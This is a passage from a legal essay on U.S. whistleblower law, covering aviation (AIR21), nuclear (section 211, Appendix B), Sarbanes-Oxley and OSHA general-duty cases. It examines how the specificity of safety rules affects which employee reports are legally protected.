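For its first two decades, AIR21 would have done little for someone in Green's position. The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001) applied to an "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier", and it defined a contractor as a company that performed safety-sensitive functions for a carrier. Ralee made parts for Boeing and Northrop, which are not airlines. Regulatory density was high because the FAA had detailed rules on manufacturing, but the statute did not cover the employers subject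 to them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators traced the crashes largely to decisions about design and certification. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, signed in December 2020, which extended AIR21 to companies that hold FAA certificates for designing or producing aircraft, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The act also replaced "air carrier safety" with "aviation safety", so a report about a factory no longer has to be framed as one about an airline. The FAA now lists employees of American aircraft and component manufacturers among those the whistleblower program covers.

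The change largely settles the dispute that divided the California Supreme Court in *Green*. Justice Baxter had objected that the FAA's quality-control regulation bound Boeing and not its supplier. AIR21 now names suppliers, and it requires the employee's information to relate to a violation, but not necessarily one by the employer. An inspector at a parts maker could say that the company's defective parts were causing Boeing to break its obligations to the FAA.

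But the act extended AIR21 to more employers without adding rules to the FAA's regulations. Brian Terry, the engineer who refused to sign a vibration report, would still have had to find a rule that applied to preliminary design. He might also have had trouble showing that AIR21 covered his employer, because coverage depends on somebody holding a certificate. A new company working on its first aircraft may not hold one yet, even though its engineers are already making decisions that will be expensive to reverse.

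### How federal rules can block a state claim

Many employees would prefer to sue under state law, which may offer a jury, more time to file and punitive damages. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress meant federal law to govern alone. Aviation employers have two main arguments that it overrides employees' state claims. The first relies on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The second relies on court rulings that federal safety regulation is so thorough in some areas that it leaves no room for state law.

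AIR21 does not specify whether workers can still bring whistleblower claims under state law, and judges have disagreed. In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), a flight attendant sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute after refusing an assignment that she believed would exceed the FAA's limits on duty hours. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against her. It reasoned that airlines need a minimum number of attendants on board, so a state law that lets attendants refuse assignments can disrupt service. It also saw AIR21 as evidence that Congress wanted federal law to govern air safety whistleblowing.

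The Third Circuit took a narrower view in *Gary v. Air Group* (2005). Gary, a pilot, had told his superiors that a colleague was not qualified to fly, and he sued under New Jersey law after losing his job. He had not refused to fly, and the court thought his complaint was too remotely connected to the company's service for the Deregulation Act to block the claim. This seems the better reading for ordinary reports, because a manager can receive a complaint without canceling a flight, and AIR21 does not expressly take away existing state rights.

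*Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014) was decided on the other argument. Martin Ventress, a flight engineer, had raised safety concerns, including one about a seriously ill pilot who was allowed to fly. He sued under California law, saying the airline had retaliated by ordering psychiatric evaluations. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that federal law displaced his claims because a court would have to decide whether he was medically fit to fly, a subject that federal rules already occupied. It added that federal law does not displace every retaliation claim in aviation. It should be less likely to displace a claim like Green's, because a jury can decide why a company fired an inspector without deciding who is fit to fly.

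The detailed federal rules that might have supported a report by Ventress thus helped to defeat his state claim. AIR21 would probably not have given him another claim against Japan Airlines, because it covers American carriers. An employee of an American airline can file an AIR21 complaint, but has only 90 days to do so. If that employee files only a state claim and a court later rules that federal law displaces it, the 90-day deadline will almost certainly have passed.

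## How nuclear quality-assurance rules make most safety concerns reportable

Brian Terry had no aviation rule to cite because the FAA does not regulate preliminary design. An engineer at a nuclear plant is less likely to lack a rule to cite. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has many technical rules for particular equipment. It also requires every operator to run a quality-assurance program, which means writing procedures for safety-related work, following them, keeping records and correcting defects. An operator that does not correct a known defect can therefore break a federal rule even if no rule mentions the defective part.

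### What section 211 protects

In 1978, Congress added the nuclear whistleblower statute to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which had created the NRC. Lawyers call the statute section 211, although it was section 210 until 1992. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Employee protection*, lists six kinds of conduct for which an employer may not punish an employee.

Clause (A) protects employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main statute on civilian nuclear power. Clause (B) protects employees who refuse to do something that either act makes unlawful, if they have told the employer what they think is illegal about it.

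Clause (C) protects testimony before Congress, or in a federal or state proceeding, about any provision "(or proposed provision)" of the two acts. The clause can therefore protect an employee who testifies that the law has a dangerous gap, even if nobody has broken the law.

Clause (D) protects employees who start, or are about to start, a proceeding under either act or a proceeding to enforce a requirement imposed under one. Clause (E) protects testimony in such a proceeding. Clause (F) protects employees who assist or participate in one, and ends with a catch-all for "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the two acts. Courts have not read the catch-all as broadly as they could. Protecting public health and safety is one of the acts' purposes, so in theory the catch-all could cover almost any serious warning about a reactor.

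The statute applies to companies that hold or have applied for an NRC license, and to their contractors and subcontractors. Congress added the NRC itself and the Department of Energy in 2005. Because the statute covers applicants, employees can be protected years before a reactor runs, whereas AIR21 covers an aircraft manufacturer only if somebody holds a certificate. A company that is still designing its first reactor and has not applied for anything may fall outside both statutes.

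An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, twice as long as under AIR21. The two laws' tests for causation are essentially the same. If the department has not issued a final decision within a year, the employee can take the case to a federal court, which aviation employees cannot do. The statute does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation without direction from their employer.

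### The NRC's own rule against retaliation

Clause (A) of the statute mentions only violations of the two acts, but most of a plant's obligations are in regulations and licenses issued under them. The NRC's parallel rule, section 50.7 of its regulations, makes clear that violations of these also count. It protects employees who tell the NRC or their employer about possible violations of requirements imposed under either act, even if no formal proceeding follows.

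Of the two agencies, only the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate and compensate the employee. The NRC can fine the employer or suspend or revoke its license. The NRC (2007) clarified by rule that it can also fine contractors and subcontractors directly.

Employers can still discipline people for legitimate reasons, because an employee's protected activity "does not automatically render him or her immune from discharge" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). But they may not make any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage an employee from giving safety information to the NRC. This ban appears in section 50.7 and in a parallel NRC rule on transporting radioactive material, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection* (2025).

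### The 18 criteria of Appendix B

The quality-assurance rules are in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added them in 1970 after incidents and near-misses showed that formal programs were needed to prevent design and construction errors, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in 2026. A company applying for a license must describe how its quality-assurance program satisfies Appendix B, and it must carry out that program once licensed.

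Appendix B is a management-based rule, which requires a company to write and follow its own procedures. Its 18 criteria cover the work from beginning to end: program organization, design, purchasing, written instructions, parts identification, welding and other special processes, inspection, testing, instrument calibration, storage, defective parts, corrective action, records and audits.

Criterion I requires that people who do quality-assurance work have enough "authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and check that somebody has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. An inspector whose construction manager orders her to stop writing up bad welds because the project is late can therefore complain about the order as well as the welds.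 No comparable rule covered Richard Green's position at Ralee.

Criterion XVI does the most to make safety concerns reportable. It requires measures to ensure that the company promptly identifies and corrects "conditions adverse to quality", which include failures, malfunctions, deficiencies, deviations and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, the company must also find the cause, prevent a recurrence, and document the matter for management.

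### From a corroded bolt to a protected report

Suppose an electrician at a nuclear plant notices corroded bolts on a rack of emergency batteries, and no NRC regulation mentions such bolts. Appendix B applies anyway, because the batteries would power safety equipment in an accident. If the corrosion has left the bolts weaker than the design requires, it is a deficiency and therefore a condition adverse to quality.

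Metal corrodes even in well-run plants, so the corrosion alone does not break a rule, but the operator must correct it promptly once someone identifies it. If the electrician's supervisor tells her to keep the corrosion out of the plant's problem-reporting system, or if months pass without a repair, the operator may be violating Criterion XVI. If she then reports that the bolts are still corroded, she is reporting a possible violation, and she does not have to prove that the rack would have collapsed.

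A missing record can be a violation even if the equipment is sound. Criterion XVII requires enough records to show that quality-related work was done properly. If nobody can find the record of how tightly a worker fastened new bolts, an electrician can report the missing record without claiming that the bolts are loose.

A skipped check can break Criterion V, which requires companies to follow their written instructions when doing quality-related work. Criterion X bars people from inspecting their own work, so a worker who signs off on his own weld may have broken the rule even if the weld is perfect.

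Appendix B can help even when the plant has followed its procedure but the procedure is too weak. The aircraft-parts inspector had no anchor rule in that situation. Criterion XI requires a test program that includes all testing needed to demonstrate that equipment will perform satisfactorily in service. A nuclear inspector could argue that a test unable to detect a known type of crack does not demonstrate this. Even if she were wrong, she would have a rule on which to base a reasonable belief.

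Appendix B raises regulatory density because it applies to kinds of failure that its writers never listed. But it covers only work that affects a plant's safety-related functions, such as preventing accidents or limiting their consequences. It doesn't cover a leaking cafeteria roof, and it usually doesn't cover a complaint that the NRC's own standard is too lax. For example, if a plant meets the flood protection level in its license but an engineer thinks the NRC underestimated the river's flood risk, the operator may have no deficiency to correct. The engineer may then have to rely on the catch-all provision or the protection for testimony.

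### The duty to report defects to the NRC

Part 21 of the NRC's regulations also requires plant operators and suppliers of safety-related components to report defects to the government. A company that discovers a departure from a technical requirement in a purchase order generally has 60 days to evaluate whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person must notify the NRC within two days after that. A supplier that cannot do the evaluation must tell its customers about the departure so that they can evaluate it.

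Part 21 requires a company to notify the NRC of a serious defect because of the danger it poses, whatever caused it, and failing to do so is illegal. An employee who knows that managers are withholding information about such a defect can therefore report a possible violation of Part 21. This allows a statute that protects reports of illegality to cover some reports about danger.

A company that supplies safety-related parts to a nuclear plant therefore cannot argue, as Ralee did, that the rule binds only its customer.

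### The inspectors who told only their employers

Appendix B requires inspectors to report problems inside the company. For years, it was unclear whether the law protected them when they did. The 1978 statute contained only the catch-all and what are now clauses (D) to (F), which concern proceedings, and it did not mention complaints to an employer.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the inspectors in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984). Mackowiak was a quality-control inspector for a contractor at a plant being built in Washington State. The court pointed out that NRC regulations gave inspectors authority and organizational freedom so that they could observe construction independently. Their daily work was part of how the NRC enforced its rules, and they could not do it properly if their employers could fire them for finding problems.

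Later that year, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Brown & Root v. Donovan*. Charles Atchison, an inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, lost his job after filing an internal report about work that did not meet requirements. The Labor Department ruled for him, but the court reversed. It read the catch-all in light of the proceedings listed before it and held that an employee must have some contact with a government body to be protected.

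The Tenth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), a case about James Wells, a quality-assurance employee at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. Inspectors who did the same work under the same NRC rules now had different protection depending on where their plant was.

The Fifth Circuit's reading of the statute was defensible, since Congress could easily have mentioned complaints to employers. But it perversely let an employer fire an inspector for following Appendix B and reporting a defect to management, when she would have been protected if she had bypassed management and called the NRC first. An employer who wanted to get rid of a troublesome inspector therefore had a reason to do it quickly, before she contacted the NRC.

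Congress settled the question in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which added clauses (A), (B) and (C). The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* shows the changes line by line. The 1992 Act also extended the deadline for complaints from 30 to 180 days and introduced the contributing-factor test. The NRC interpreted the new law as covering employees who bring concerns directly to their employers or are about to do so, and revised its regulations to match. California did not extend section 1102.5(b) to internal reports until 2013.

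But clause (A) protects internal reports of an "alleged violation", and danger alone doesn't qualify. Congress extended protection to reports made to more people, but the statute still mainly covers reports of illegality. It works well for nuclear employees because Appendix B gives them so many possible violations to allege.

### Safety concerns that were too vague or already reported

A worker at a nuclear plant can describe nearly any dispute as a matter of safety, and courts have looked for limits. The Labor Department ruled for Gregory Sprague, a contract worker who had asked for the results of a radiation scan after radioactive material contaminated him on the job. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *American Nuclear Resources v. Department of Labor* (1998), holding that an employee's conduct must implicate safety "definitively and specifically" and that an incidental question with some possible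 connection to safety was not enough.

The Ninth Circuit, which had been generous to Mackowiak, drew a similar line in *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). Nuclear plants record problems in condition reports, one way of carrying out Criterion XVI. David Sanders, who worked at the Columbia plant in Washington State, objected to the severity level the plant had given one of these reports. The court held that the statute did not protect his objection. It reasoned that the plant had already identified the problem and that the dispute was an ordinary disagreement about classification, without a close enough connection to a concrete and continuing safety concern.

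This is a reasonable limit, because plants write large numbers of condition reports and their staff must constantly argue about priorities. But the classification of a problem can have legal consequences, because Criterion XVI requires a company to find the cause of a condition and prevent it from recurring only if the condition is significant. A manager who deliberately labels a serious problem as minor may be avoiding that duty. An employee in Sanders's position would have a stronger claim if he said that the lower rating would leave a specific hazard uncorrected, or that the plant was using ratings to avoid investigations. Having many rules makes it easier to tie a complaint to one of them, but the complaint must still be about something a rule forbids.

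### Why state claims survive in the nuclear industry

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that federal nuclear safety law displaces state whistleblower claims in *English v. General Electric* (1990), even though federal law controls nuclear safety at least as thoroughly as aviation safety.

Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric plant in North Carolina that made nuclear fuel. She complained to managers and the NRC about safety violations, including coworkers' failure to clean up radioactive spills. When the company did not respond to her satisfaction, she left some contamination on her worktable, marked it with red tape, and later showed a supervisor that it was still there. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean it up and dismissed her. A Labor Department judge found in her favor, but the Secretary of Labor threw out the complaint because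 she had filed it after the 30-day deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The Supreme Court unanimously let her suit go ahead. It accepted that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, and that the threat of damages might influence how companies run their plants. But it found this influence too indirect for federal law to displace her claim. General Electric also argued that Congress had meant to deny any remedy to employees who deliberately break safety rules, and that long, expensive state lawsuits would undermine the quick federal procedure. The Court saw no real conflict, because the bar applied to complaints under the federal statute, and employees who wanted their jobs back still had good reason to use the federal procedure promptly.

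Congress reinforced this result in 1992 by providing that Section 211 does not "expand, diminish, or otherwise affect" employees' other rights under federal or state law. AIR21 has no such provision. An inspector at a California nuclear plant can file a complaint with the Labor Department and also sue under section 1102.5(b), relying on Appendix B in both cases.

### The rewriting of the NRC's rules since 2025

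On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had 18 months, until November 2026, to issue final rules. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings and questioned whether the agency had evaluated their cumulative effect on safety.

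Many of the rule changes under Executive Order 14300 were still unfinished in autumn 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major change to reactor rules under the order came in late October. It lets applicants use test data from government reactor programs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on September 1, listed the final version of the main quality-assurance proposal as expected in February 2027.

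The NRC cannot repeal section 211, because only Congress can change a statute. None of the rulemakings on the NRC's March 2026 list had employee protection in its title, although a broad package could still amend section 50.7. In March 2026, the NRC adopted Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors that includes an employee-protection section, according to CounselStack. An earlier draft of Part 53 had separate quality-assurance rules. *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* applied Appendix B instead, because the drafted rules were nearly identical to it and a second set would burden suppliers. The final Part 53 also relies on Appendix B.

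The July 2026 proposal would add Appendix T as an alternative to Appendix B. The NRC cited complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, has had no substantive update since 1970 and is unfamiliar to many suppliers. A company could choose Appendix T only for a plant that copies one already built and operated, with no change to the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of the equipment in the original plant's licensing basis. It would also have to submit its procedures for carrying out the new requirements.

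Appendix T has 11 criteria instead of 18, but it would not necessarily cover fewer concerns. It would still require companies to control work, keep records, identify failures and prevent them from recurring, so the electrician could probably still report her corroded bolts. It would add explicit requirements for software, which Appendix B lacks, and would extend to some equipment that is important to safety without being formally safety-related. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, judged it an adequate substitute and suggested allowing it for first-of-a-kind plants too. But the committee also found the proposal inconsistent about which equipment it covers. Employees would face that uncertainty when deciding whether a problem breaks a rule.

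Two changes could weaken employees' position more. Appendix T would set stricter requirements for items that matter more to safety, so an employee might have to argue about how important a part is before she could show that anyone had neglected a duty. It also explicitly requires that people who carry out independent assessments be free from management, whereas Criterion I protects the independence of everyone who performs quality-assurance functions. An ordinary inspector under pressure to meet a deadline might therefore find it harder to identify a rule against that pressure. The proposal might also end NRC oversight of some suppliers, which would leave the NRC more dependent on suppliers' employees to report defects.

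Other proposals would more directly remove rules that could support an employee's safety complaint. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes one from September 2026 that would reduce routine recordkeeping and revise the duty to report defects. If a plant no longer has to keep a certain record, an employee who notices that it is missing has no violation to report.

The clearest example is the NRC's proposal to replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with duties that depend on defined dose thresholds. The Senate Appropriations Committee letter singled out the loss of this requirement for concern. Suppose a supervisor sends workers into a radioactive area without temporary shielding that would have halved their exposure at little cost, and every dose stays under the legal limit. An employee who objects can now cite the requirement.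 Under the proposal, the employee might have no violation to report if the exposure did not trigger one of the threshold-based duties.

The shielding would be as useful as before, and the text of section 211 would be the same. But the employee would have to rely on the catch-all in clause (F) and persuade a court that objecting to a lawful dose is an action to carry out the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act.

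## How the wording of a safety rule affects who can rely on it

The NRC's proposal on radiation doses would change the form of the rules while keeping doses regulated. "As low as reasonably achievable" is an open-ended standard, which sets a goal or level of care that people must interpret case by case. A duty that begins at a defined dose is closer to a prescriptive rule, which states exactly what a company must do. The form matters to whistleblowers because it determines what they have to know before they can reasonably believe that somebody broke the rule.

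Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or jury decides afterwards whether particular conduct met a standard. An employee who reports a breach of a standard is therefore predicting a decision that nobody has made yet. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question. A long regulation can leave the crucial point open with a word such as "adequate", while a one-line ban can be definite.

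### One skipped leak test under three rules

Suppose a company ships 400 gas heaters without testing them for leaks. An employee complains to her manager, loses her job and sues under a statute that, like section 1102.5(b), protects employees who report violations of any kind of binding rule.

If a regulation requires a leak test at twice the normal pressure before any heater ships, a worker can report a skipped test without understanding gas seals or showing that a heater would have leaked. A packer who noticed 400 blank lines in the test log could make the report. The log and the shipping records will probably show whether the company broke the rule. The company can respond that it did run the test, that the regulation does not cover this model, or that the regulator granted an exemption, but not that its engineers thought the test was unnecessary.

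But if every heater passed the required test in a warm factory, an employee who warns that a new plastic seal leaks in freezing weather has no breach to report. The aircraft-parts inspector who thought a required test was too weak had the same problem.

A duty to test heaters "adequately" would cover the seal and might cover the skipped leak test. But the employee would need some idea of what adequate testing involves, including what the leak test detects, what other checks the company ran and what competent manufacturers normally do. The evidence would include expert witnesses, industry practice and past failures, and the experts might disagree. The company could present her report as one side of a professional disagreement, saying that it had tested a sample of seals and run computer simulations, and that its engineers reasonably judged this to be enough.

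Under an open-ended standard, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the testing was inadequate. A test engineer can show this more easily than a packer, who may have no basis for judging whether simulations can replace a leak test. Such a standard covers more hazards than a prescriptive rule, but fewer employees can confidently rely on it.

Finally, suppose the law requires the company to write a test plan and follow it, and the plan includes the leak test. The employee has to know what is in the plan, so the rule is most useful to people with access to the plan. The main evidence is the test log and the version of the plan in force on the shipping date. The company could reply that the plan allowed exceptions or that a manager had properly amended it before the heaters shipped.

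If the company had left the leak test out of the plan from the start, the employee could complain only that the plan was inadequate, and she would need a law that requires an adequate one. Appendix B requires one for nuclear plants, but not every management-based rule does.

One broad duty may forbid as many safety failures as a hundred prescriptive rules, but it gives an employee who reports one of those failures a less certain claim to protection. Regulatory density can therefore overstate how much protection an industry's employees have.

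### When companies write the rules themselves

Regulators have good reasons to let companies write their own procedures. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that this approach makes most sense when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Meat inspectors, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to ship before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points and keep records. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. California's SB 53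 relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

An employee can report a company for ignoring its plan only if the law requires the company to follow it. The food rules require this, but a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies only to plan how they could use less of them, not to carry out the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The law may therefore reduce pollution quite effectively, but an employee whose company doesn't carry out its plan has no violation to report.

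Massachusetts's planning rule requires companies to evaluate "appropriate" technologies and procedures, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies and inspectors may not know what counts as appropriate. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is more definite. It lists the situations for which a company must have clear written instructions, such as startup and emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. A worker who has had no refresher training for four years can recognize the breach without judging the quality of the training.

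Management-based rules make regulators unusually dependent on employees. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year, and in roughly half the visits the production line it had chosen to examine was not running. On those visits, inspectors could check only the company's own records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic who warned that companies have little reason not to falsify such records, particularly where whistleblowers lack protection.

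An employee who reports a false temperature record has a strong claim, because the record either matches what happened or does not. An employee who knows of a hazard the company left out of its plan is in a weaker position. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies gain little by listing hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find and that would be expensive to fix. These are also the hazards that regulators most need employees to report. The employee could argue that the hazard analysis was incomplete, but the company would probably reply that its specialists had considered the risk too small to include.

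### The demand that reports match a fraud law

Cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act show what can happen when employees rely on open-ended laws. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. It protects employees of public companies who report conduct they reasonably believe violates the federal statutes on mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. Not all AI developers are public companies.

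Some SEC rules are precise, but the fraud statutes forbid schemes to defraud without listing every act that counts as one. An investor who sues for securities fraud typically has to prove, among other things, that a false statement was important, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that it caused a loss. An employee who finds one false record will rarely know whether all of these things are true.

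*Platone v. FLYi* concerned how closely a report must match these laws. Platone, an airline employee, raised a concern about flight pay that the pilots' union was supposed to reimburse. According to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Fourth Circuit leaves SOX whistleblower out in the cold*, an administrative law judge found that she had a reasonable basis to believe that company officials were involved in fraud, and awarded her back pay.

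The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board reversed that decision in 2006. In passages quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006), the board held that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to the subject of a listed law. Platone had raised a possible breach of union policy and a worry about collecting a debt. The board wrote that the act does not protect every complaint about "how a public company spends its money and pays its bills". A federal appeals court upheld the board's decision in 2008.

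The board had reason to set some limit, because almost any waste or mistake costs a company money, and an employee could otherwise present nearly every workplace complaint as a matter of concern to shareholders. But the new test made judges focus on how closely a report matched a fraud law, although the statute made protection depend on what the employee reasonably believed. Employees with no legal training were likely to do badly under the test.

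### False test times in a drug trial

The Administrative Review Board changed its approach five years later in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), a drug safety case involving two employees of a company that tested drugs for manufacturers. The case had not reached a hearing, so the board assumed that their allegations were true.

Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that the charts of four people in an AstraZeneca study were missing the times of certain cognitive tests. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer complained to the study's coordinator, who told her it was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a manager responsible for the accuracy of trial data, reported the same entries and later reported false times for blood samples. Their employer, Parexel, dismissed Sylvester for not being a team player and Neuschafer because her personality did not fit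 in.

The entries appeared to violate the clinical research standards that the FDA regulates, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect workers simply for reporting violations of FDA rules, so the two women had to connect the false times to fraud. They argued that Parexel was sending false data to clients by mail and internet, and that it had told shareholders it strictly followed the research standards. An administrative law judge dismissed their complaints, partly because their reports had not mentioned fraud, shareholders or the SEC.

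The Administrative Review Board reinstated the complaints. It traced the phrase "definitively and specifically" to nuclear cases such as Gregory Sprague's, in which courts had used it to limit the vague catch-all in section 211. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such catch-all; it lists the laws that count and uses reasonable belief as its test. The board held that employees do not have to explain that belief to their managers or wait for a violation to happen. They also don't have to show that a false statement was important, that anyone made it deliberately or that shareholders lost money.

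This part of the ruling matters most for open-ended laws. Under a prescriptive rule, an employee who has seen the blank test log has seen most of the evidence of a breach. Fraud depends on facts that employees often cannot see, such as a manager's intent. If employees had to establish those facts before speaking up, the act would protect very few people outside the finance and legal departments.

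The board did not fully settle the status of the old test. Two of its judges complained in a separate opinion that the majority had called the test inappropriate without deciding whether employees might still have to meet it at a later stage.

The board also had to distinguish *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), in which a drug manufacturer's employee lost after complaining that the company had not properly carried out FDA-required training. The board noted that Livingston's case had gone further than the pleadings and that the alleged misconduct was different. The second difference seems important. Both employees could point to FDA requirements, but a falsified record is easier to see as fraud because a false time on a chart is a false statement whatever anyone thinks of the study, while people can disagree about whether a company has carried out training properly.

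### The fire-safety designs that nobody reviewed

Before 2011, several federal appeals courts had adopted the "definitively and specifically" test. Some later avoided deciding whether it still applied. In 2013 the Tenth Circuit upheld a win for a Lockheed Martin communications director who had reported that an executive was misusing company money. The court left that question open because her report would have met the test anyway, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015).

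The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, rejected the old test in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). Christian Nielsen managed fire engineering for AECOM, an engineering company. He said that a subordinate had let people mark fire-safety designs as approved without reviewing them, and that the company fired him after he pressed executives to act. The court found the board's reasoning in *Sylvester* persuasive because many employees have no training in recognizing illegal conduct.

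Nielsen still lost because the Second Circuit held that he could not reasonably have believed he was reporting fraud against shareholders. He had not claimed that any federal statute or regulation required the review, that AECOM had submitted the designs to an outside body for approval, that the poor review had created a specific hazard, or that the designs were connected to an important project. The court contrasted his claim with those of Parexel employees, who had described false data in trials for major clients under FDA-regulated standards.

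The court also doubted that the board should have excused employees from even approximating the elements of fraud. It wrote that a reasonable belief cannot be "wholly untethered" from the listed laws. Employees in the Second Circuit therefore do not have to describe a violation in legal terms, but they need facts that connect what they saw to a violation. This can be difficult for a safety employee. Being qualified to say that nobody had checked the designs did not qualify Nielsen to say what the lapse meant for investors.

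A federal regulation requiring the review would have helped Nielsen, but he would still have had to connect the breach to fraud. Under section 1102.5(b), a reasonable belief that AECOM had broken the regulation would have been enough to satisfy the content condition.

Employees have stronger claims when they can point to a more specific duty or to earlier misconduct. In 2014 a federal trial court in New York let Yang, an insurance company's chief risk officer, pursue a claim that her employer had left required information about risk out of its SEC filings. According to the Department of Labor's summary, she had to identify the conduct she thought illegal, but not the law it violated. The Third Circuit allowed a claim by an accountant at Tyco Electronics who had challenged its accounting practices. His suspicion of fraud was reasonable partly because the company had already had a well-known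 scandal.

Courts still require the belief to be objectively reasonable in these cases because the act's text requires it. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), a railroad case, the Second Circuit described its approach in *Nielsen* as "firmly grounded" in the words "reasonably believes", according to a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. A whistleblower statute without those words might protect an employee whose sincere belief would fail the test applied to Nielsen.

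## How a general duty to prevent hazards can stand in for detailed rules

A general-duty clause legally requires the prevention of serious hazards that no specific rule covers. The best-known American example is section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main federal law on workplace safety. It requires employers to rid their workplaces of "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees, or are already doing so. OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, also writes detailed standards under it. The agency can rely on the general duty only if no standard covers the situation, as OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations, has noted. In 1970 a House committee explained that the clause would protect employees in circumstances so unusual that no standard yet covered them.

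### How the clause makes a hazard illegal

Read literally, the clause would make employers liable for recognized hazards that they could not prevent. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that reading in 1973. Quimbee's case summary, *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, describes a foreman who was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when the engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The court held that employers must eliminate every preventable form of hazardous conduct, but that Congress had meant the duty to be achievable. It ruled for National Realty because the company already had a policy against riding on equipment and the government had not shown what more the company should have done.

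Later courts turned this reasoning into a four-part test. The government must prove that a workplace condition or activity presented a hazard to an employee, that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard, that the hazard caused or was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible way existed to eliminate or materially reduce it.

In the gas-heater example, the employee who found that a new plastic seal leaks in freezing weather had no rule to cite, because every heater had passed the required test. Suppose the company also uses these heaters in its own warehouse, where a leak could cause an explosion and kill workers. The company has seen her test results and could replace the seals cheaply. If it leaves the heaters running, it is probably violating section 5(a)(1), even though no regulation mentions plastic seals. Her warning about the danger would then also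 be a report of a legal violation.

Section 11(c) of the same act forbids employers to punish employees for complaints "under or related to" the act, which the Labor Department interprets to include good-faith complaints to the employer. But employees have only 30 days to file a complaint with the department, and only the department can take the employer to court.

She has better options in California. Section 6400 of the state's Labor Code requires every employer to provide a safe and healthful workplace, and section 6310 protects employees who complain to their employer or a government agency about unsafe conditions. California courts have applied section 6310 to conditions that an employee reasonably believes are unsafe, whether or not a standard covers them. She can also sue under section 1102.5(b), because sections 5(a)(1) and 6400 are both statutes that her employer may have violated.

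### Killer whales and other unusual hazards

In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum pulled a SeaWorld trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into the water during a show in Orlando, and she died. OSHA had no standard on working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty. In the D.C. Circuit case *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), SeaWorld disputed only two of the four elements, whether the hazard was recognized and whether OSHA's remedy was feasible.

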